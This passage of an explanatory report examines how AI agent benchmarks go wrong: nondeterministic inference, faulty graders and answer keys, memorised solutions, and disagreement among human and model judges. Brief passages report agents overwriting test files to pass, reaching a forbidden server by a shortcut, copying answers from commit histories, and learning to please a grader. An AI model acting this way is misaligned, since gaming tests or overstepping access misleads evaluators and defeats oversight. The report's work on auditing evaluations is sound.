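Later that month, developers added the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running models on servers. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34%. It recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

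In *LLM-42* (January 2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues objected that this slows every request, although few need identical output. They ran 11 requests together in SGLang, which produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required identical output, all had to use the slower mode, and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative produces tokens at full speed and checks them afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, the server recalculates the recent ones in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If the recalculated tokens match, the server sends them to the user. If they differ, it keeps the recalculated token at the first mismatch, discards everything after it and continues from there. Mismatches are rare enough for this to work well, and only requests that need identical output go through the check. When one request out of 11 needed identical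 output, the server produced 911 tokens per second.

In August, Zhao and colleagues proposed another method, CoRun, which fills empty places in the batch with dummy requests so that the batch size stays constant while the model generates its reply. It also processes each new prompt separately. CoRun processed 15 to 324% more tokens per second than the deterministic mode of vLLM, another popular server program. It works best on busy servers, because on quiet ones most of the computation goes into dummy requests.

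By November, the slowdown had shrunk much further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines already add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Results vary because the server switches between routines as the batch size changes. Their system, Detent, searches for the combination of routines that is fastest for the expected traffic and fixes that choice in advance. With this tuning, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal per token on two large models, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes already built into SGLang and vLLM.

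Detent was also faster than LLM-42 in most comparisons, even when Detent made every reply repeatable and LLM-42 made only 2% of them repeatable. But Detent's speed depends on the traffic matching the expected pattern. In the worst case, one model took about four times as long with settings tuned for a different kind of work as it did with the right settings.

A shop that rents its model can't install any of these systems, because the provider controls the server. The guarantees also apply only while the model, hardware and server software stay the same, and they cover only the model's reply to identical text. If the order database returns a new timestamp or the customer adds a comma, the text changes and the agent may take different steps.

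### Whether an agent should be repeatable

Removing the variation would most clearly help with debugging. Suppose the refund agent once paid the wrong customer, and a programmer wants to know why. On an ordinary server, the agent might behave correctly the next 50 times. If the server is deterministic and the harness recorded every message and tool result, the programmer can reproduce the failure exactly. Thinking Machines Lab argues that engineers too readily accept small numerical differences because models are already random, and that doing so can hide real bugs.

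Repeatability also makes published results easier to check. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same set-up could rerun a request and confirm that the output is identical. Two teams with different scores could then rule out server load as the reason.

But identical reruns don't make a comparison between two agents precise. Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 70% of many slightly different wordings of a request. If the agent is deterministic, ten runs with one of those wordings will either all succeed or all fail, so they can't show the 70% rate. When the shop adds a sentence to the agent's instructions, the agent receives a new text for every request, so some outcomes will change by luck, in either direction. The shop still needs many tasks to tell whether the new sentence helped.

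Joshi and colleagues make a broader case against determinism. They found that models that seemed perfectly reliable on standard prompts often failed when the researchers reworded or reordered the prompts. They also argue that a single fixed answer hides rare but dangerous ones, and that an attack that works once on a deterministic model will work every time. A thief who discovered a message that produced an undeserved refund could keep sending it. Randomness offers limited protection, though, because the thief could resend the message until it worked.

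Much of this case is against testing a model once, on one wording, at temperature zero. A tester can avoid that mistake and still have repeatable runs. SGLang's deterministic mode lets the user supply a seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices. The same seed gives the same reply even above temperature zero, but different seeds can give different replies. The shop could run each task with 100 seeds to estimate how often the agent fails, then replay any failure exactly. Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is valuable for debugging, regression tests and some audits, and mainly object to making it the default.

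The KTH study provides stronger evidence against temperature zero. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at zero. In R2E-Gym, it solved 34.4% at temperature 1 and 19.2% at zero. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that randomness helped the model explore different solutions. Another possible explanation is that always choosing the most likely token can make a model repeat itself. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

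The other two models gained little or nothing from randomness. Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero, a difference well within the variation between runs. Qwen3-32B averaged 16.4% in nano-agent at both temperatures. A team can't assume that its agent will behave like either of these, so it should test at the temperature it will use with customers. Testing DeepSWE-preview only at zero for consistency would have underestimated its performance by 11 to 15 points, and its scores would still have varied between runs.

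## How often automatic graders and answer keys are wrong

Running an agent many times shows how often the grader passes it, which equals the agent's success rate only if the grader is right. Audits of popular benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 found faults that moved scores by tens of percentage points and sometimes changed which agent ranked first.

### Two conditions for a valid test

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for agent benchmarks. Task validity requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task tests. Outcome validity requires that an agent passes if and only if it did the task. The paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on these conditions, includes checks on whether agents can access the answer key, whether data from earlier runs remain in the environment,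 and whether anyone has measured the accuracy of a language model used as a judge.

They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity. Eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The table lists some of the faults, including two in CVE-Bench, a separate benchmark they used to try out the checklist.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
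|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes impossible requests by leaving the database alone | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
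| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on web applications) | The grader looked for a command in a log without checking that it had run | 32.5 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Agents could reach a forbidden server by a shortcut | 10 points too high |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real AI systems, while those for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an idle or cheating agent could score. The latter don't mean that published scores were 38 or 100 points too high, because an agent that reads the ticket rules and correctly refuses a request deserves to pass. Still, the idle agent beat one based on GPT-4o, which scored 35%, so a reader who saw only the scores would have picked the idle agent.

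### What an imperfect grader does to a score

Suppose an agent does a share *p* of its tasks correctly. The grader fails a share *f* of the correct work and passes a share *g* of the wrong work. Then:

measured success rate = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*g*

The table uses a grader that wrongly fails 10% of correct work and wrongly passes 20% of incorrect work.

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of recorded failures that are really correct work |
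|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 16% |
| 90% | 83% | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 93% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

If an agent's true success rate is 60%, the two errors almost cancel, because it loses 6 points to false fails and gains 8 from false passes. At 90%, it loses 9 points and gains only 2, because it produces more correct work for the grader to reject and less wrong work for it to accept. A grader that is good enough for a mediocre agent can therefore be too inaccurate for an excellent one. Most of the 60% agent's failed runs contain real mistakes, but more than half of the 90% agent's failed runs are correct work that the grader rejected.

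This grader also shrinks every difference between two agents' scores by 30%, so a true gain of 10 points looks like 7. The tester then needs about twice as many tasks to detect the gain, because the number required is proportional to the inverse square of the difference.

A tester who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true success rate = (measured rate − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*)

A measured success rate of 83% gives a true rate of 0.63/0.7, or 90%. But testers rarely know the grader's error rates precisely. If the false-fail rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, the true success rate could be between 84% and 97%, however many runs the tester does.

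The effect of grading errors also depends on whether they are spread randomly over runs or concentrated in certain tasks. If the grader randomly fails one correct run in ten, a perfect agent's pass^5, its chance of passing a task five times in a row, is only 59%. If the answer key is instead wrong for one task in ten, the perfect agent's pass^5 is 90%, because it fails the same tasks every time. Tasks that good agents keep failing are therefore a sensible place to look for wrong answer keys, and several audits started there.

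### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 programming problems that the KTH researchers used, was an attempt to repair a faulty grader. In the original SWE-bench, from 2023, each problem came from a bug report or request that programmers had already dealt with in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report or request and the old code. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen, and the agent's solution has to pass them all. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the other checks that everything else still works.

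Some of these tests rejected correct solutions, and some problem descriptions left out details that the tests required. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500.

By early 2026, progress on those 500 problems had slowed. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked every fault they reported.

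They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem asked for a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for work that the description didn't ask for. One came from a change that fixed three bugs in a mathematical function. The description mentioned only one of the bugs, but the tests covered all three.

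OpenAI audited only problems that its model found hard, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500. If all of them require luck or inside knowledge to solve, an agent with neither could score at most 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time.

The selection also made it hard to find tests that accept incorrect solutions. Agents can pass such tests with wrong code, so the problems that use them would probably not have been among the 138. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that agents had passed 5.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without a correct solution, making 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard wrong. Passing code can also be unacceptable for other reasons. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which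 project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed.

### Models that remembered the answers

OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a setting named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this setting had been added around version 4.1 of the software. Its training data evidently included the project's later history.

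To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models about every problem in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to elicit what they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the reference solutions, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed too much. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced the description and the solution, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced an exact solution from a short piece of the description. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorized.

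Memorised answers and faulty tests make each other worse. A capable agent that has never seen the diagram problem will probably choose its own name for the function and fail, while a weaker agent that remembers `get_annotation` may pass. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and advised other developers to stop too, because the test then rewards agents for having seen the answers.

### What 80.3% means when 30% of the tasks are broken

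OpenAI recommended replacing it with a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which had longer tasks. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks, it found some memorised material, but no model could reproduce a complete solution.

OpenAI also audited this benchmark, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code to see whether a programmer could have worked out any missing details. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers judged each flagged task, forming an opinion before they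 saw the automatic analysis.

The first review, which was agent-assisted, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete work pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the first review. The other faults were tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour.

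OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The estimate could be too low, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found 15 to 24% of the tasks to be unsolvable. The two figures are compatible because a task with weak tests is broken but easy to pass.

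A score of 80.3% means the agent passed 587 tasks. If the engineers' count is right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the agent must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It could have done so by submitting incomplete solutions that weak tests accepted, guessing what a strict test required, or finding the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code.

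The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the agent did on the 482 sound tasks. The agent could have passed anywhere from 338 of them (70%), if it passed all 249 broken tasks, to all 482, if it passed only 105 broken ones. An agent that scored 75% on the full set might be better.

The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 417 more tasks, is more informative because broken tasks alone can't account for it. Even if all 249 broken tasks had gone from fail to pass, the other 168 would have to be sound ones, a gain of 35 percentage points on the sound tasks. Unless copying explains much of that gain, the models did improve, though nobody can tell exactly how much from the scores.

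### Wrong answers in τ-bench's airline tasks

In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench's answer keys against the shop's and the airline's written policies. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks were faulty.

In one task, a customer's flight was late. The airline's policy allowed compensation only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. The answer key still required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent had to break the policy to pass. In another task, the customer could take three free bags or none, but the key accepted only a booking with none.

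The instructions for the simulated customers were often vague too. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when two were on file and only one was correct in the answer key. Cuadron and colleagues found such gaps in 31 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. They estimate that errors in the benchmark limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. The retail tasks were the ones Yao and colleagues had run more than 40 times each while building the benchmark.

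After Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and filled in the instructions, GPT-5's airline score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, and Qwen3-Thinking's from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 moved from last place to first, with a 20-point lead over Qwen3-Thinking that the old scores didn't show. The original gaps between the three models were small enough to be due to chance on 50 tasks, and the fuller instructions made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

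Kirgis and colleagues reached almost the same count before they knew of that work. They first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used the patterns they found to write instructions for two language models. The models read each trajectory and the answer key, without seeing the grade, and judged whether the run should have passed. People then checked the results. The team found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answer keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

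When they removed those tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the 25 faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%, because an agent sometimes matched a wrong key once by luck but rarely five times in a row. A tester who relied on the original figure would have blamed the agents' inconsistency for failures that the answer key caused.

Wrong answer keys distort other measurements too. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. When the researchers left out the faulty tasks, the agents' confidence matched their results much more closely, because an agent that is confident and correct but marked wrong looks overconfident. The agents' consistency from run to run did not reliably improve.

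Yao and colleagues' benchmark now has a successor with corrected tasks, τ³-bench, which its maintainers released in March 2026. They mark the original as outdated.

### A grader that overwrote the evidence

A correct answer key doesn't help if the grader applies it to the wrong data. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a fault through 4,320 runs of 30 τ-bench retail tasks. The benchmark's grader works as follows:

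1. It records a fingerprint of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution.
3. It compares the two results and returns a verdict.
4. It leaves the database as the reference solution left it.

The first verdict is unaffected, because the grader takes the fingerprint of the agent's work before the reset. The benchmark's own software uses that verdict, so scores produced in the standard way do not have this fault. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the conversation had ended. By then the reset had erased the agent's work, so the grader compared the reference solution with itself. In a minimal test, an agent that said goodbye without touching the database passed the database check.

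Chen could not repeat the runs because the models' provider offered no way to reproduce them, so he reran every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 results matched the originals exactly, as did the database verdicts for the 137 runs that had ended at the step limit and never reached the faulty code. Correcting the labels lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. In terms of the earlier formula, the second grading had passed 83% of the wrong runs and failed none of the right ones.

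| Agent's model | Success rate before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The agent that had ranked first fell to third. Its original lead could have been due to chance, and so could the gap between the new first and second agents, but both are now clearly ahead of it.

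Other developers had already reported the underlying flaw. One found that the grader also added the reference solution's steps to the list of the agent's actions. These added steps appeared in 65% of the records in a public archive of 2,334 airline runs, and 58 of those records showed a complete, correct sequence even though the agent had called no tools. Anyone who checked only that list would have accepted the grader's wrong result.

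Even the corrected rate depends on the accuracy of the rest of the grader, which looks for required figures in the agent's messages. The grader accepts a required number inside a longer one, so if a customer was due 54.04, an agent that said 154.04 would pass that part of the check.

### Testing the grader

Chen treats the grader as software and tests it. A run that accomplishes nothing should fail, and the reference solution should pass. Grading a run twice should give the same verdict and leave the database unchanged. Grading the runs in a different order shouldn't change the verdicts. To test his eight checks, Chen planted seven types of fault in graders for two τ-bench domains and a small artificial one, much as mutation testing does with ordinary programs. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that observably changed a grader's behaviour. All three misses were versions of one fault,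 in which the grader hid its own errors. None of the checks would have detected the problem with 154.04.

Such checks can detect a broken grader but not an answer key that contradicts the policy. Somebody has to examine individual tasks and runs, including passes, to find that kind of error. OpenAI's first audit and the one by Kirgis and colleagues both started from failures, which is an efficient way to find correct work that the grader rejected but tends to miss wrong work that it accepted. A shop could instead have staff review random samples of passes and failures. Suppose its refund agent passes 83% of runs, and the staff find that 2% of the passes were wrong and 53% of the failures were right. The true success rate is then about 0.83 × 0.98 + 0.17 × 0.53, or 90%. The shop doesn't need to know the grader's error rates in advance, but its staff must be able to tell a correct refund from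 a wrong one.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a rule for public benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, a benchmark's owners would publish audit results, the tests' hidden requirements, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, a second score on the sound tasks would have replaced the range of 70% to 100% with a single figure.

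### Work with stronger checks

Some tasks have a much more reliable grader. In a machine-checked proof, the agent writes every step in a formal language, and a proof checker such as Lean tests each step against fixed rules. A wrong proof could pass only if there were a fault in the checker or in the assumptions it starts from. Because the checker rejects every failed attempt, the measure that matters is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

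The proof checker guarantees only that the code satisfies the written statement. A shop could have an agent prove that its refund function never returns more than the customer paid. The proof would hold for every price, which no number of ordinary tests could show. But if the statement left out the deduction that the shop's policy requires for late returns, the proof would not show whether the function applies it.

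When an agent rewrites an existing program, the old version can serve as the answer key. Engineers can give both versions the same input and compare the results, much as testers in the 1980s compared two independently written programs. This makes very large jobs easier to check.

ProgramBench, a benchmark that Meta released in May 2026, uses the same idea on 200 programs, from small utilities to the database engine SQLite. The agent gets the user documentation and a working program that it can run but not read, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, an AI agent with access to the original code wrote the tests. Each test had to pass on the original program, which rules out tests that demand something the original doesn't do, and fail on a dummy, which rules out tests that any program would pass.

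A comparison with the old program still covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and a faithful copy includes the old program's bugs. Vetto, a company that builds such tests, released its own set of 50 tasks with further controls against duplicate tests, faulty environments and cheating. The refund agent's shop could use the same method to check the amounts the agent pays against those from its old refund software, but it has no old program that shows what the agent should say to an angry customer.

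## Whether people or models can judge open-ended work

Suppose the shop asks an agent to find out why returns rose in the spring and to write a report for its managers. A program can check that the figures match the database, but not whether the agent found the right explanation or left out something the managers needed. Designs pose the same problem, and so does code that other programmers will have to maintain. Testers usually ask people who do such work for a living to judge it.

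Some researchers use a later event as the standard instead. *TastyBench* tests whether models can recognise promising research by asking them which papers gained citations fastest, though it suggests that citations may be a flawed measure. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reviewers' verdicts on 1,099 real research proposals as their standard. The shop could wait to see whether returns fall after its managers follow the report, but returns might have fallen anyway.

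### METR's study of 296 code changes

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared automatic tests with the judgement of maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code. It used SWE-bench Verified, in which tests alone decide whether an agent passes. In a real project, a maintainer also reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project.

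METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers worked in a private copy of each project as it stood when the problem arose, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

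The maintainers' acceptance rate, adjusted for their own inconsistency, was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Some rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem, despite passing the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

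METR also estimated the length of task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts or a round of feedback could fix many of the faults, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also says benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. The study covered one benchmark and one harness, and even its newest model is now more than a year old. The automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rates, but this difference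 mostly disappeared when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap between the two measures, but only weak evidence that the gap was growing.

### Why maintainers rejected code their projects had accepted

METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes that human programmers had written for the same benchmark. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47 and all of them passed the automatic tests.

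The maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable on average, and METR infers that whether a nearly acceptable change is accepted depends partly on personal judgement. The acceptance rate may also have been lower because the problems were old and the maintainers did not have the automatic checks that normally run on each change.

To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% became an adjusted score of 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems, and that the maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing changes even after adjustment, but these averages imply a share closer to 40%.

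Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers reject good changes by models as often as good changes by people, and that they never accept bad ones. The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. The maintainers might also have accepted some changes because they recognised them from their own projects, which would make the 68% too high and the adjusted gap too wide.

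### One false fail in 27 problems, or 75 in 138

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that had failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing changes for 27 problems. They found only one problem (3.7%) where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. Yet OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found that 75 of 138 problems had tests that were too strict or checked for work the description didn't mention. OpenAI explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

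How each group chose its problems could explain most of the difference. OpenAI examined only problems that were hard for its model, and faulty tests are more common among those. If the other 362 problems had no such faults, the 75 it found would be 15% of the whole benchmark. METR's result is consistent with that, because one problem in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR's 31 changes were not a random sample either. They came from a pilot and a later check, and from only three projects.

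The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution. METR could find such a test only if an agent had submitted a good solution to that problem. Even then, the maintainers might have rejected the agent's solution too, since they rejected a third of the merged human changes.

Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of all the problems in the benchmark were flawed. The 82 seriously faulty problems that OpenAI found already make up 16% of the benchmark, so sampling doesn't explain why Epoch AI's estimate is lower than OpenAI's figure. Either the two organisations disagreed about what counts as a flaw, or at least one of them miscounted.

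### How often experts agree

Maintainers at least share a project and its conventions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tested models on a much wider range of work across 44 occupations, including legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. Its tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For the 220 public tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, usually one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour.

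Two experts who compared the same work agreed 70.8% of the time, if cases where only one of them declared a tie count as half agreement. A model OpenAI trained to grade the work agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time.

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 70.8% is lower than it looks. Suppose one piece of work really is better, there are no ties, and each expert independently picks the better one with probability *q*. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

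agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

The experts' 70.8% agreement implies that each picks the better piece about 82% of the time (*q*). On the same assumptions, the model grader does so about 74% of the time. The grader is therefore about 8 points less accurate than an expert, while the agreement figures differ by 5 points. But if two experts disagree because they want different things from a report, neither is wrong and *q* has no meaning.

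### Judging research proposals

Research plans are even harder to judge because nobody knows yet how the research will turn out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten researchers judge 135 AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

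Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when the researchers were still confident afterwards, and just 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion involved strong confidence.

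Baig and colleagues also had a model classify 129 disagreements from the discussions by cause. In some, somebody had misread the proposal (17%) or did not know of earlier work (9%). More careful reading would fix many of these. But in 23% the researchers expected different results, for example in how well a technique would work in new situations, and in 21% they put different weight on importance, novelty and practicality.

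To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about after discussion. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. These pairs were unusually clear, so that figure doesn't measure how well researchers judge proposals in general.

Claude Fable 5, the best of the 19 models tested, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and the worst model matched them 41% of the time. The test used only 92 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Fable 5 was therefore barely above chance, and the order of the other models means little. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

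A commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four more to discuss it, and the models had no discussion stage. More time might raise both figures. But METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also found models weak on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed tests useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

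### Biases of model graders

A biased grader can favour the wrong agent, however many tasks the tester adds.

Some models' verdicts depend on which piece of work comes first. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, the probability Qwen3.7-Max gave each one changed by 25 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation, since asking again in the same order changed it by 16 points. For Fable 5, both figures were about 4 points.

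The models also gave too much weight to the question behind the proposals. Both researchers and models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered it. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models still based 42% of their decisions mainly on how well each one answered it. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs.

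The models also weighed the proposals' merits differently from the researchers. They mostly preferred the proposal they had rated more important, but their importance ratings had little relation to the researchers' preferences. Their novelty ratings matched those preferences better but had almost no influence on which proposal the models chose.

Graders may also favour work by related models. OpenAI's *GDPval* grader, built from GPT-5, agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models than on work by other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often prefer their own answers, but lower agreement alone doesn't show whether the grader's errors favoured OpenAI's models.

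An agent can also learn to produce whatever a grader likes. If the grader of the shop's reports rewards confident explanations, an agent that learns this will give them even when the data are unclear. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression.

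### Rubrics, comparisons and calibration

A rubric is a written list of what a grader should look for. For an agent's reply to an angry customer, the shop could ask whether it acknowledged the delay and gave a date for the refund, rather than whether it showed empathy. Two graders will agree more often on the specific questions. Fable 5's accuracy on the proposals rose from 46% to 60% with the researchers' rubric. But models still focused on the question, despite the rubric's instruction not to. A rubric also cannot settle whether a proposed technique will work. It can state which qualities matter most, but then the score reflects the priorities of whoever wrote it. An agent can also satisfy every item with a reply that still annoys the customer.

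Comparing two pieces of work avoids the problem that one person may give a piece a 3 where another would give it a 4. Testers can also show each pair in both orders and average the results, as Baig and colleagues did, so that neither piece gains from its position. But the models whose verdicts changed most with the order still tended to judge less well after averaging. A comparison also shows only which report is better, and both could be too poor to use unless one is a person's work that the shop would have accepted.

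Calibration means checking a model grader against human verdicts on a sample of the work, then changing its instructions or correcting its scores. Baig and colleagues changed the instructions by adding examples of human judgements to the rubric. Kimi K3's accuracy rose from 59% to 66% and Claude Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%, though both changes could be due to chance. The models' explanations showed that they often used the examples to guess at a researcher's habits, such as a preference for certain techniques, instead of learning to recognise a good proposal.

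A correction to the scores can also fail if the grader's error rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents each write acceptable reports 60% of the time, and the grader passes 80% of the acceptable reports from both. It also passes 10% of the first agent's bad reports but 30% of the second's, because the second agent uses a model related to the grader's. The first agent will score 52% and the second 60%, although they are equally good. Applying the same correction to both scores won't remove the gap, so the shop needs human verdicts on a sample of each agent's reports.

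Even human verdicts are uncertain, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison over their automatic grader, which they offer because it is faster and cheaper. They excluded 12 of the 220 tasks from automatic grading, for reasons such as missing internet access and incorrectly displayed fonts.

### What disagreement does to the meaning of a score

Some people conclude from these results that no score for open-ended work can mean much on its own, and METR's figures support this view. If maintainers accept only 68% of code that was good enough to merge, an agent whose code was just as good would also score about 68%. A reader who mistook that score for the agent's success rate would think it failed about a third of the time.

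Testers can reduce disagreement by keeping only the clear cases, but then they measure agreement only on those cases. *TASTE* reached 77% agreement partly by leaving out pairs on which the researchers were unsure or gave similar scores. The shop's managers may care most about such cases, because they don't need help to choose between an excellent report and a terrible one.

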